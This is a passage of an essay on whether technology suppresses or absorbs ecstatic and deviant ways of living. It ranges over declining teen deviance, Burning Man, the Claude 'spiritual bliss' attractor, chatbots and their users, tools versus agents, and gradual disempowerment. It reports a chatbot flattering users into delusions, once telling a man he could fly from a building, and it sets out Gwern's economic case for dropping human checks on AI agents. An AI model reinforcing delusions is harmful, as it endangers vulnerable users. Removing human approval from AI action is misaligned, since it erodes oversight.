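Deviance has survived less well than ecstasy. "The Decline of Deviance", an October 2025 essay by the American psychologist Adam Mastroianni, collects evidence that people have been breaking fewer rules and taking fewer risks since the 1990s. *The Decline of Deviance 2* (Mastroianni, 2026) repeats some of the first essay's figures for 1995, when half of American high school students drank, 35% smoked, and 10% had at some point brought a weapon to school. In the federal government's 2023 survey of the same age group, about 22% drank and fewer than 4% smoked cigarettes, although about 17% used e-cigarettes.

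He thinks culture has become less adventurous as well. In an earlier essay, he counted the sequels, remakes and spin-offs among each year's top-grossing films. They made up about a quarter until 2000 and have made up more than half every year since 2010.

Mastroianni thinks people behave because they have more to lose, not because of engineers or their values. Somebody who can expect seventy more healthy years and a decent job has a good reason not to risk them. He describes a very funny improviser from his college who spent years trying to make a living from comedy, then went to law school because he was tired of not being able to afford flights to his friends' weddings. Being a poor comedian meant giving up less when nobody could fly to weddings.

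In this account, comfort crowds out deviance, which is closer to Nietzsche's story of the last man than to Sirius's story of the engineers. Mastroianni is more cheerful about the change than Nietzsche. He complains that people read his first essay as bad news, even though the decline in deviance includes less crime and far fewer teenage pregnancies.

His critics offered other explanations, and he answers several of them:

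- **The internet made everyone afraid or made everything alike.** He says it came too late. Most Americans didn't have broadband until 2007 or a smartphone until about 2012, and many of the declines had started well before that. He does think the internet sped things up. Fast copying wears out every new idea in days, and anyone who can sell to the whole world has a reason to avoid offending any part of it.
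- **Life got too expensive for artists.** He thinks it was always hard to be one, and that earlier artists put up with poverty because the alternative wasn't much better.
- **People became more tolerant.** He partly agrees. Some of what used to be deviant, such as premarital sex, is now unremarkable.
- **He is out of touch.** A blogger named Jenn says the interesting work has moved to places like YouTube and Roblox, where he isn't looking. He calls this plausible but points out that young people are biased too, because everything seems new to them.

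The reply that people have become more tolerant matters most for Sirius's worry. If a norm disappears, deviance falls even though nobody behaves any differently, and that is a gain in freedom. But tolerance can't explain the whole decline, since murder has also become rarer and is as deviant as ever. Teenagers also use less marijuana than teenagers did in the 1990s, even though it is legal for adults in 24 states and they consider it less risky than earlier teenagers did.

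Prosperity can't be the whole explanation either, because Americans also got much richer between 1960 and 1991, while the recorded rate of violent crime more than quadrupled. Mastroianni could reply that people need a generation to get used to being safe, but then he would have to explain why the delay was so long. Most of his firmest figures also concern harmful deviance. No agency counts pranks, so harmless deviance could have stayed just as common while violence fell.

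He does briefly describe how the mainstream absorbs deviance. Piercings and death metal once separated people from polite society, but now a teenager can get both at the mall. Deutsche Bank is one of the main sponsors of New York's Pride parade. In 1989, the sculptor Arturo di Modica illegally left his *Charging Bull* near Wall Street. Officials impounded it, then put it back on the street. The sculpture survived because several officials were lenient, but it no longer breaks any rule and has become a tourist attraction and a symbol of the financial district.

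### Iceland's natural highs

People in Iceland planned the fall in teenage drinking, whereas Mastroianni says the improvement among American teenagers happened "basically by magic". In the late 1990s, Icelandic teenagers were among the heaviest drinkers in Europe. Researchers began surveying them regularly and looking for what set the sober ones apart. The country enforced a curfew for children, parents signed agreements about supervision, and Reykjavik gave families money for organised sports, music and dance. Between 1998 and 2016, the share of 15- and 16-year-olds who had been drunk in the previous month fell from 42% to 5%.

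Part of the idea came from the American psychologist Harvey Milkman, who thought teenagers use drugs to change their state of mind. If so, adults could offer them natural highs instead, such as dancing. In this case, officials set a goal, measured how far they were from it and reached it, partly by promoting a source of ecstasy.

Iceland had no comparison group, and teenage drinking fell in many other countries over the same period, so the programme may explain only part of the decline. It clearly did a lot of good, but it is also the closest thing in this history to what Sirius feared. It deliberately replaced nights out that parents didn't know about with a different kind of experience, such as a five o'clock dance class with an instructor.

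### Engineers in the desert

Sirius imagined some people refining their rationality on Less Wrong while others lived in an endless Burning Man, but in Silicon Valley they are often the same people. In 1998, Google's founders put the festival's stick figure into the company's logo to show that they had gone to Burning Man. Turner (2009), a communication scholar at Stanford, studied the connection in *Burning Man at Google* through archives, interviews and his own visits. He reports that thousands of technology workers had been attending the festival for more than a decade, and argues that its bohemian ethos supported new ways of producing things at Google.

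At Burning Man, people work in teams on elaborate projects, mostly without pay, share what they make, and mix friendship with professional contact. These practices benefit a company that wants engineers to put their free time and enthusiasm into shared projects. Turner called the festival "a ritual structure with which to celebrate dominant modes of engineering practice" in *Introduction*, a message he sent to a mailing list in June 2009. According to *The Search Engine on the Other Side of Black Rock* (2009), a blogger's account of one of his talks, he compared the festival's role to that of Boston's Protestant churches for the industrial firms of Lowell, Massachusetts.

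Turner told Stanford News (2018) that companies like Google had worked with people from the festival to create and test new products, including interactive mapping software. He also noted reports that wealthy visitors were buying their way in and treating the festival as another guided experience to cross off a list.

Turner's account meets the test for absorption, since it shows who benefits and how. But it differs somewhat from what Ellul and Marcuse described. For Ellul, ecstasy is a rest from technical work that makes the work bearable. In Turner's account, the festival is closer to practice for the work, because people enjoy doing in the desert what they will later do in the office. There is also no evidence that the experience is any worse for an engineer because his employer gets better software as a result.

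Burning Man began in 1986, twelve years before Google existed, so it didn't need the company to survive. The danger in this kind of absorption is that a patron may support only what it can use. A festival of collaborative building suits a software company well, but one that made people quit their jobs or want to sit in silence for a year would get little help from it with mapping software.

The case also weakens Sirius's first premise, that the people who build the technology have a narrow view of human life, because many of them travel to a desert for ecstatic experiences.

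### Machines that talk like mystics

The system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report that the AI company Anthropic released with the model in May 2025, describes the model producing ecstatic language that its engineers hadn't put there. Researchers connected two copies of the model and told them little more than that they were free to do as they liked. In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations were about cosmic unity and included thanks, Sanskrit words, strings of emoji and blank messages standing for silence.

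The researchers called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state because conversations tended to slide into it from different starting points. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per conversation and "dance" about 60 times. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. The pattern also appeared in about 13% of automated safety tests in which the model had a task to do. In one test, the model began by planning a criminal network for an auditor and ended with the gateless gate of Zen Buddhism. Anthropic says it didn't train the model to behave this way.

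Alexander (2025), in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, compares this to asking an image generator to copy a picture, then copy the copy, and so on. A bias too small to notice in one copy becomes a caricature after many. If Claude leans slightly towards spiritual talk, each copy of the model will push the other a little further. If, for illustration, every reply were 10% more mystical than the message it answers, the conversation would be about twice as mystical after 7 turns and about 17 times as mystical after 30. This fits another of Anthropic's results, in which copies that could end the conversation usually did so after about 7 turns, when they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other but had not reached the bliss.

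A slight preference grows through repetition, much as it does when models' jokes turn out alike, so a model's ecstatic language may come from the same source as its clichés. That language is also not evidence that the model felt anything, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether what models say about emotions is connected to experience. Stuff's *AI models might be drawn to spiritual bliss* (2025) is more dismissive and says that such software has no goals or desires and that developers gain when people think it understands.

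The pattern has since disappeared. In April 2026, Anthropic repeated the experiment with several models for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview. Conversations between copies of Opus 4.1 ended in bliss 32% of the time, but none did from the 4.5 generation onwards. Copies of two later models mostly ended by exchanging single emoji, while 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation couldn't end. Anthropic doesn't give a reason for the change. It may have been a side effect of training the models to flatter people less, or it may have had another cause.

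Some of what replaced ecstasy looks more like play. When a tester repeatedly sent the AI model Mythos Preview only the word "hi", it wrote long serial stories. In one, eleven animals from the land of Hi-topia set out to defeat the villain Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter. Whatever was or wasn't going on inside the model, its engineers had clearly built a machine that could produce silly things.

### People who follow them

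A model can be drawn into this kind of spiral with a person as well as with a copy of itself. In May 2025, Miles Klee of *Rolling Stone* interviewed people whose partners had come to believe that ChatGPT was revealing cosmic truths to them. It had called one man a "spiral starchild" and a "river walker". The following month, Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times* wrote about Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who had asked ChatGPT about the theory that the world is a simulation. Over the next week, it persuaded him that he was trapped in a false reality, and told him to take more ketamine and see less of his friends. He didn't jump from the top of a nineteen-storey building, but when he asked whether he could fly from it, ChatGPT told him that he could if he truly believed it.

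These stories closely resemble older accounts of mystical experience, in which people also felt that they had learned something tremendous. William James called this the noetic quality. But Torres's belief about flying was irrational, not just non-rational, because it was false and could have killed him. People who miss rapture at technology conferences are not asking for dangerous false beliefs.

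The number of people who develop delusions involving chatbots is hard to estimate. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With the 800 million weekly users the company claimed at the time, that would be about 560,000 people. The figure doesn't show that the chatbot made them ill, because any group of 800 million people will include millions with a psychotic disorder. Some would have had similar delusions without a chatbot, about television for example. Individual cases are better evidence that a chatbot can make delusions worse, because the chatbot agreed with the person and elaborated on the belief at any hour.

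OpenAI had a commercial reason to build an agreeable product. In April 2025, it withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because the model had become too flattering, and said it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions. So these people's revelations came partly from a system tuned to please them. This is a form of absorption, although OpenAI didn't set out to sell revelations and has since tried to make its models challenge delusions.

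In the societies Bourguignon and Evascu studied, trance was an institution, and such institutions often include people who know how to bring a dancer out of it. Torres was alone with a chatbot, which has no ceremony for ending the experience. Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter whom *The New York Times* described in August 2025, became convinced over three weeks that he and ChatGPT had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He asked it dozens of times whether this was real, and it kept reassuring him. He began to recover only when he asked a different company's chatbot, which told him that it almost certainly wasn't.

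### Which outcome the evidence supports

Most of the clear cases of suppression happened without engineers, with Iceland's programme the main exception. Clergy, colonial officials and nervous rulers closed the carnivals, and ordinary people chose safety as they got richer. Private ecstasy has survived better than the communal kind, which takes up streets and working days and is easy to ban. Technical societies often absorb ecstasy where it is useful or sells well, and this doesn't always spoil the experience.

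| Evidence | Outcome it best supports | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Trance in about 90% of 488 societies | Survival through farming and the growth of states | Very few of the societies were industrial |
| Laws against carnival and public dancing | Suppression of communal ecstasy | Repeated bans suggest that people kept dancing |
| The spread of Pentecostalism | Survival, including in large cities | Many members never enter a trance |
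| American reports of mystical experience | Survival in private | The 1962 figure is probably too low, and newer questions differ |
| Falling deviance since the 1990s | Suppression through comfort, and some absorption by the market | The best figures concern harmful behaviour |
| Iceland's youth programme | Suppression of drinking, and absorption of dance as a substitute | Teenage drinking fell elsewhere too |
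| Burning Man and Google | Absorption, with survival for the people who go | Turner studied one festival and one industry |
| "Spiritual bliss" between AI models | None of the three, since nobody knows whether the models feel anything | The pattern disappeared in later models |
| Chatbot users with mystical delusions | Absorption into a product, sometimes with serious harm | Some of these people would have become ill anyway |

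## Tools that amplify people and systems that replace them

There is a strong argument for Sirius's hope that tools which merely amplify people would protect variety:

1. People want different things.
2. A tool helps its users get whatever they want, and wants nothing itself.
3. So if everybody has better tools, everybody can go further in their own direction, and people end up more different than before.

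An optimiser pushes out dancing when its objective omits dancing, but a tool with no objective can't push it out in this way. The tastes of the tool's engineers hardly matter either. In 1981, the Japanese company Roland released the TB-303, a small electronic box its engineers designed to replace a bass player. It didn't sound much like a bass, and Roland stopped making it in 1984. Young producers in Chicago then bought second-hand ones cheaply and used them as instruments, twisting the knobs while they played. The producers made acid house, which people danced to all night.

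Tools also make eccentric projects easier to pursue. Someone who wants to stage a strange opera no longer has to persuade a patron, an orchestra and prop makers that it is a good idea.

### Licklider, Engelbart and Vinge

The hope that computers would amplify people is older than the personal computer. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a close partnership in which people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work in between. He had logged his own working hours and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, mostly by looking things up and plotting graphs. To his embarrassment, he often chose what to work on by how much clerical effort it would take. Drudgery had therefore been limiting the goals he pursued as well as wasting his time, and a machine that removed it would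 give him more to choose from.

Licklider wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". He expected machines to outdo the brain at most kinds of thinking eventually, and he saw the partnership between people and computers as temporary. Based on an Air Force estimate, he allowed five years to develop it and fifteen to use it, then added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. He had also noticed that the remaining staff in some large automated systems were there "more to help than to be helped", mainly doing the jobs that nobody had managed to automate.

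The engineer Douglas Engelbart was more optimistic in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He wanted to increase people's ability to understand complex problems, and he left room for hunches and a "feel for a situation" alongside electronic aids. In his main example, an architect designs a building on a screen while a computer, his "clerk", works out the consequences. The computer calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6:00 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it. He could in principle decide to build something ridiculous, but Engelbart doesn't mention that possibility, since his users are people like diplomats, executives and scientists with urgent problems to solve.

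Vinge contrasted AI with intelligence amplification, or IA, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He thought IA would probably reach superhuman intelligence more easily than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in humans. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments and make art.

Vinge had hoped to find that intelligence amplification was clearly safer than AI, but he couldn't. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create a sinister elite. Vinge added that people have evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be gentler than an amplified human. This is a problem for Sirius, who treated amplification as a way of stopping short of the Singularity. Vinge saw it as one way to reach the Singularity, so the superior mind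 that overwhelms everyone else's way of living could be an amplified human.

### Whether tools stay tools

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed around 2011 that advanced AI could remain a tool rather than become an agent. Both calculate which action would do best by some measure, but a tool only displays the result, while an agent takes the action. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route that the driver can ignore.

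The pseudonymous essayist Gwern replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools. His economic argument is that a person who has to approve everything becomes the slowest part of the process. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes, with a machine working for 90 and a person checking the result for 10.

| Machine's speed | Machine's part | Person's check | Total | Gain from dropping the check |
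|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 90 min | 10 min | 100 min | 1.1 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 9 min | 10 min | 19 min | 2.1 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 0.9 min | 10 min | 10.9 min | 12 times faster |

The check takes ten minutes in every row, but a company gains more by dropping it as the machine gets better. In a field like high-frequency trading, a firm that kept the check would soon lose to one that didn't.

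Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it should be at least as good as a tool, provided it learns when not to act. It can also seek out the experience it needs. For example, a robot arm that learns only from recordings of random movements may never have an example of a successful grip, because gripping takes a long and precise sequence of movements. If the arm can try movements itself, it will improve on its best attempt.

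The human-computer chess teams Vinge asked for appeared, but their history is discouraging. According to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the computer suggested moves and the human picked among them. From about 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes a misclick, and the humans now mostly prepare openings.

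Another of Gwern's cases, YouTube's recommendations, bears more directly on variety. YouTube replaced a system that predicted which video people would watch next with one that learns from the longer-term effects of its recommendations. One of its developers called this the site's largest launch improvement in two years and said it could "lead the users toward a different state". Most viewers probably didn't notice the switch, but it created an incentive to change their tastes rather than only serve the ones they already had.

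Gwern's view faces decent objections. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that collections of narrow services could win economically despite the advantages of agency. Language models also got much of their ability from predicting a fixed body of text, which doesn't require acting in the world. But developers then gave those models browsers, programming tools and long tasks. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says they did this because it makes business sense and users want it. The economic half of Gwern's argument has so far held up well, though he allows that regulation or the fear of rare disasters may slow the shift from tools to agents.

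Even if agents win out over tools, people could still choose the goals. Someone who hires a gardener is using an agent, and the garden is still hers. But a large goal contains many smaller ones. If Anna asks a system to organise "a good party", it has to choose the music, the guests and when everybody goes home. She could specify all of these, but then she would be organising the party herself. The more she delegates, the less of the party comes from her, and if her friends delegate to the same system, their parties may resemble hers, just as chatbots' metaphors resemble each other.

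### When the person makes the result worse

People might stay involved without any rule requiring it if a person and a machine together did better than a machine alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

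The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When people were better, adding the AI improved on both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. In one experiment, people spotted 55% of fake hotel reviews correctly and the AI 73%, but together they scored 69%. In the same set-up with pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the machine.

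The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of them involved AI systems much weaker than today's, and their average results are out of date. It matters more that the results depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task, because AI systems have since overtaken people at many more tasks.

Newer medical studies fit the pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave descriptions of medical problems to 1,298 people in Britain. The language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than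 35%, no better than people using their usual methods. The models in both studies are old, but newer ones would help only if people could get the right answer out of them and recognise it.

Creative work looks more promising for people working with AI. In tasks where participants made something, Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations outperformed the better of the two alone, with an effect size of 0.19. This estimate comes from only 34 results, and the difference could be due to chance. The result fits a later finding by Li and colleagues that a human planner made a chain of AI-written stories more varied without making them less creative.

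All of these experiments depend on a score, and much of non-rational life doesn't have one. A hospital has a good reason to remove a doctor who makes the diagnosis worse, but efficiency is no reason to remove Anna from her own party. So these results suggest that people will lose their place mainly in work and administration, and that the dance floor is safe from this kind of pressure as long as the people who run the work don't need the space.

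### What people hand over now

Anthropic's Economic Index reports track how people use its model Claude. Anthropic classes a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input, and as augmentation if the user learns, works through the task with Claude or asks for feedback. According to PPC Land, augmentation made up 53% of conversations on the Claude.ai chat service in February 2026, up from 52% in November 2025. Anthropic (2026) also reports a slight rise in augmentation among businesses that build Claude into their own software, though its January report had described their use as mostly automated.

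The newest edition, from June, gives no overall split. Instead, Anthropic (2026) compares chat and Cowork, its tool for office tasks, with Claude Code, which can work alone for long periods. People delegate more in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output, mostly because they handle the same tasks differently there. A typical blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but one human prompt in Claude Code. The difference remains when the same model does the work. So the 53% in chat could stay stable despite a large shift towards automation, because people may be taking the work they want to delegate elsewhere.

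Sorting AI use into automation and augmentation gives useful evidence about labour but weak evidence about whether people still choose their own goals, because neither category indicates who chose them. A person who types "translate this document" counts as automating, though she has decided what she wants. A man who spends an hour asking Claude what to do with his life counts as augmenting, even if he follows its first suggestion.

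People seem to want AI both to amplify their work and to replace parts of it. When Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 regular Claude users on their hopes for the economy in ten years, over half wanted to collaborate with AI on meaningful work, and just over half wanted it to take over the tedious parts. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. But regular Claude users aren't typical workers, and they may be wrong about their prospects.

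AI companies say they are delegating a growing part of their own research to AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and humans still supervised the work. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also said that people still set the research priorities, which is close to the division of labour Licklider expected for the early years.

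### Cars and walking

Variety could shrink even if tools never replace people and everyone keeps choosing their own ends, because one person's use of a tool changes what is available to everyone else.

The social critic Ivan Illich called this a radical monopoly in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973). Under a radical monopoly, people need a car of some brand to get around, whereas an ordinary monopoly only limits them to one brand. Illich's example was Los Angeles, where cars had shaped the city so thoroughly that they practically ruled out walking.

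Tools can replace a way of living without anyone wanting that. Suppose a town of 1,000 people has a corner shop that needs 400 customers to survive. People who buy cars start going to a cheaper supermarket on the edge of town. When the 601st person does this, the corner shop closes. The 399 who liked walking to the shops now need cars too, so everybody drives, although only about 60% of the town chose to. The cars were still tools, and the people who switched only wanted cheaper groceries.

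In *Energy and Equity* (1974), Illich added up the hours a typical American man spent driving his car, looking after it and earning the money to pay for it. The total was about 1,600 hours a year for about 7,500 miles, or less than five miles an hour. The calculation is a bit unfair, since a car can reach places nobody would walk to, such as a dance hall three towns away. For a teenager in a remote village, cars may have added much more variety to life than they took away.

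Radical monopolies can also be broken. Dutch cities were filling up with cars until the 1970s, when an oil crisis and protests over traffic deaths helped persuade governments to build for bicycles again. But the change depended on organised protesters and on governments that had to listen to them.

AI systems could create a radical monopoly even over something as pointless as dropping in on a friend. Suppose a group of friends let their AI assistants arrange their evenings by comparing calendars. This works well, and they see each other more often. But one friend, Ben, has never kept a calendar and likes to turn up unannounced. Now he finds everyone out or busy with something their assistants arranged. If he wants to see anyone, he has to get an assistant too, even though nobody has banned dropping in and his friends may miss it.

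Illich's remedy was "convivial tools", his term for tools that people can easily use for their own purposes. He liked the telephone because anybody can call the person they choose and say what they like. The TB-303 would also qualify. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, similarly asks whether every new technology serves plurality, meaning people's ability to collaborate across their differences, or centralises power. These are good questions, but they are hard to answer in advance. The telephone let Ben call ahead, for example, and soon people expected him to.

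### Being needed

Dutch protesters could change their cities partly because their governments depended on them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that AI could erode this dependence without any machine disobeying its owner. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They also do it because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight, and make and pass on culture.
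2. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions need people less.
3. People's threats to strike, leave or disobey then carry less weight.
4. Institutions that go on serving people at a cost come under pressure from rivals that don't.
5. Each loss makes the others worse. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying, for example, and a state that no longer needs taxpayers has less reason to resist.

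A general strike is an emergency for a government that gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending. If that share fell to 5% and taxes on automated companies supplied the rest, the government could wait until hunger ended the strike. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that depend on oil revenue, whose rulers can often ignore their citizens. Automated police would remove another check on the government, since human police sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd.

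Culture would change in a subtler way. Until now, a song or a joke could spread only if people liked it enough to repeat it. If AI systems write most of the songs, choose who hears them and increasingly make up the audience, a song can succeed even if no person likes it. In Bostrom's argument about competition, hard-working rivals could eliminate the party-goers, whereas here the party-goers would survive but their tastes could be ignored.

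However, being needed has also limited people's freedom to seek ecstasy or defy norms. Employers helped to close the carnivals because they needed sober workers on Monday morning. If nobody needs Anna's work, nobody has that reason to care what she does on Sunday night. Retired people already live somewhat like this, and many are freer than they were at forty. But they have votes, savings and a state that still depends on other people's work. The danger is that Anna's dance floor, street and rent would depend on institutions that gained nothing by keeping her happy.

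Critics of the argument have several replies:

- **People could live off what they own.** Workers without wages might still hold shares in the companies that replaced them, and shareholders have leverage too. This works only for people who own shares, and only while states enforce their rights.
- **Good AI advisers would warn people in time.** If everybody had a system that faithfully served them, it could tell them which policies would cost them their influence. Kulveit and colleagues think this wouldn't be enough, because a faithful adviser can tell a company's owner that the company will fail unless it automates, and be right. But advisers might also help people make binding agreements, which would remove some of that pressure.
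- **Societies look after people who have no leverage.** Parents care for babies, and taxpayers support strangers too ill to work. Those examples all depend on other people who care and have some power, though, and the worry is about everybody losing power together.
- **Oil doesn't always corrupt.** Norway is rich in oil and remains a democracy. It was one before it found the oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a fall in their dependence on citizens if they are already in place.

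Norway's case suggests that a bad outcome is avoidable, but the country still needs its people to run hospitals, schools and the army, so its experience doesn't show what would happen in a country that no longer needed its people's work.

### Merging with the machine

Sirius also worried about an intermediate case, in which people put the machines in their own heads. Vinge found the prospect strange even if it went well. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he argues that a mind that lives for thousands of years must keep growing or become something like a tape loop. Once it has grown enough, it may feel little kinship with the person it used to be. He also expected such minds to exchange thoughts so fast that they could copy and merge parts of themselves. Ecstatic dancers lose themselves only temporarily. If a thousand people merged permanently, their shared mind might keep all thousand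 ways of living, or it might settle on one with nobody left outside to object.

A brain implant can make it hard to tell whether a person's choices are their own. In 2014, Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a Dutch man, "Mr B", whose doctors had implanted electrodes deep in his brain to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some months later he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He had mostly preferred the Rolling Stones, but now he listened to almost nothing except Cash. Whenever the implant's batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites.

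It would be odd to say that the implant liked Johnny Cash. It delivered electrical pulses and had no plans for Mr B's record collection. But his taste depended on it, and he was sincere both with the batteries and without them. So asking people whether they are happy with their choices isn't enough. Some other checks would tell us more:

- **Swap the system.** If Anna goes dancing and Ben plays chess whichever system they use, the differences come from them. If both of them dance with system X and both play chess with system Y, the systems are doing most of the choosing. Researchers could try this now by randomly assigning AI assistants to a large number of people. They would need a group with no assistant too, because all the assistants might push people in the same direction.
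- **Switch it off for a while.** People should be able to do this without losing their job or their friends, and then decide whether to switch it on again. Mr B's case shows the limit of this check, since each version of him may prefer itself.
- **Ask for help with a bad idea.** A system that serves Anna's ends should help her fill a colleague's office with balloons, even if it predicts that she will regret the expense. If it keeps steering her towards something more sensible, it has ends of its own or is enforcing somebody else's.
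- **Find out who gains.** If people's tastes drift towards whatever makes money for the company that runs the system, the drift is unlikely to be self-discovery.

None of these gives a clear answer. Friends also change people's tastes, and nobody says that a man has stopped thinking for himself because his wife got him to like opera. But unlike a wife or a friend, a single system can nudge a million people towards the same tastes.

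### Proposals to build tools on purpose

Some people want to steer technology towards amplification. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that machines built to imitate people make workers easier to replace, which weakens their bargaining power, whereas machines that do new things make workers more valuable. He points out that the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital, which encourages companies to automate, and recommends removing that bias.

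The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb reply in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) that a machine can replace one person's skill while amplifying another person. Satellite navigation made a London taxi driver's memorised map less valuable, but it also let thousands of people without that knowledge drive for a living. If they are right, an official can't sort inventions into amplifiers and replacements before people use them. For example, an official who judged the TB-303 by its designers' intentions would have misclassified it.

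*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, is named after the curse of oil and makes a proposal closer to Kulveit and colleagues' concerns. It proposes that developers build AI that keeps ordinary people economically useful and spreads control of it widely. This would preserve people's leverage for as long as the arrangement lasted, but a company that followed the advice would still have to compete with companies that dropped the ten-minute check.

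Other proposals would restrict agents directly. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that nobody should build systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would enforce this partly by limiting computing power, but would allow powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and make predictions without pursuing goals in it.

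Critics doubt that such systems would remain tools. By Karnofsky's definition, a tool differs from an agent only in the last step, acting on the answer, so anyone with a very good predictor could ask it which action would work best and write a short program to carry that action out. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that engineers can't make AI systems docile just by wanting to, because training them to be more effective also tends to make them more driven. Vinge thought that laws against automation would only ensure that somebody else got it first. That was too sweeping, since countries have restricted some useful technologies for decades. But AI would be harder to restrict than most because so many people would profit from breaking the rules.

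In *Forget about artificial intelligence, extended intelligence is the future*, Ito proposes thinking of intelligence as something machines extend. He rejects the idea that machines must supersede people, and calls the Singularity a religion. His proposal is an attractive way to think about design, but it gives a company no reason to keep a person involved once that person is slowing it down.

Even a perfectly enforced ban on agents would not stop radical monopolies. Ben would still find nobody at home even if the assistants that arrange Anna's evenings acted only with her approval.

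## Arrangements that would let different ways of living coexist

Ben's problem would be smaller if he could move somewhere people still drop in on each other. Sirius's hopeful picture of rationalist communities beside a permanent Burning Man, with most people visiting both, has room for such places. He doesn't explain how this would last. At a minimum, it would require that:

- people know about both places and can afford to move between them;
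- neither place can conquer the other, buy its land or attract all its members;
- both places put up with odd people;
- visitors don't turn a place into something else.

Visitors are a bigger problem than they seem. Suppose 1,000 people live at the permanent festival and another 99,000 come for two weeks a year. On an average day there would be about 3,800 visitors, nearly four for every resident. Artforum's *Heat of the moment* (2003) reports that some of the more anarchic regulars left the real Burning Man as it became popular with the dot-com crowd. In 2000, its writer watched a parade of punks chant at these newcomers to go back to their cubicles. But visitors can contribute a lot. Turner told Stanford News about a group of engineers who invested heavily in an elaborate strip of lights for the festival and started work on it a year ahead.

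### Mill's experiments in living

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic case for letting people live differently in *On Liberty* (1859). His rule is that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. Part of his argument is about evidence:

1. Nobody knows the best way to live, and it probably differs from person to person.
2. Argument can't settle the question, because people find out what a way of living is worth by trying it.
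3. So some people have to try unusual ways of living, and everybody else can copy what works.
4. If custom stops these "experiments in living", even people who like custom lose the evidence.

Governments and courts can enforce the rule about force. But Mill feared social disapproval more than the law, because it reaches further into daily life. His arrangement therefore also needs a public that tolerates eccentrics, which courts cannot create. He thought that where public opinion punishes eccentricity, simply refusing to conform is a service to everyone.

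A superintelligence could weaken the argument from evidence. If a machine could reliably predict that Anna's commune would collapse in a year, other people would learn little from watching it collapse. Mill also argues that choosing one's own way of life is part of living well, and this argument applies even when the outcome is known. It would still give Anna a reason to start the commune, though it gives other people less reason to want her to.

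The experiments also have to differ from each other. In *Future Human Success*, Desmond (2023) examines philosophers who apply Mill's idea to human enhancement. Like Alexander Thomas, he expects competition for status to narrow people's choices. In the United States, for example, doctors can give growth hormone to healthy children who are more than 2.25 standard deviations shorter than average. Being short doesn't endanger these children's health, but it may lower their social status. Treatment can't remove that disadvantage for everyone, because some child will always be the shortest in the class. If a million families freely chose the hormone for this reason, they would all be trying the same thing, and we would learn almost nothing about other ways to live.

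### Nozick's framework for utopia

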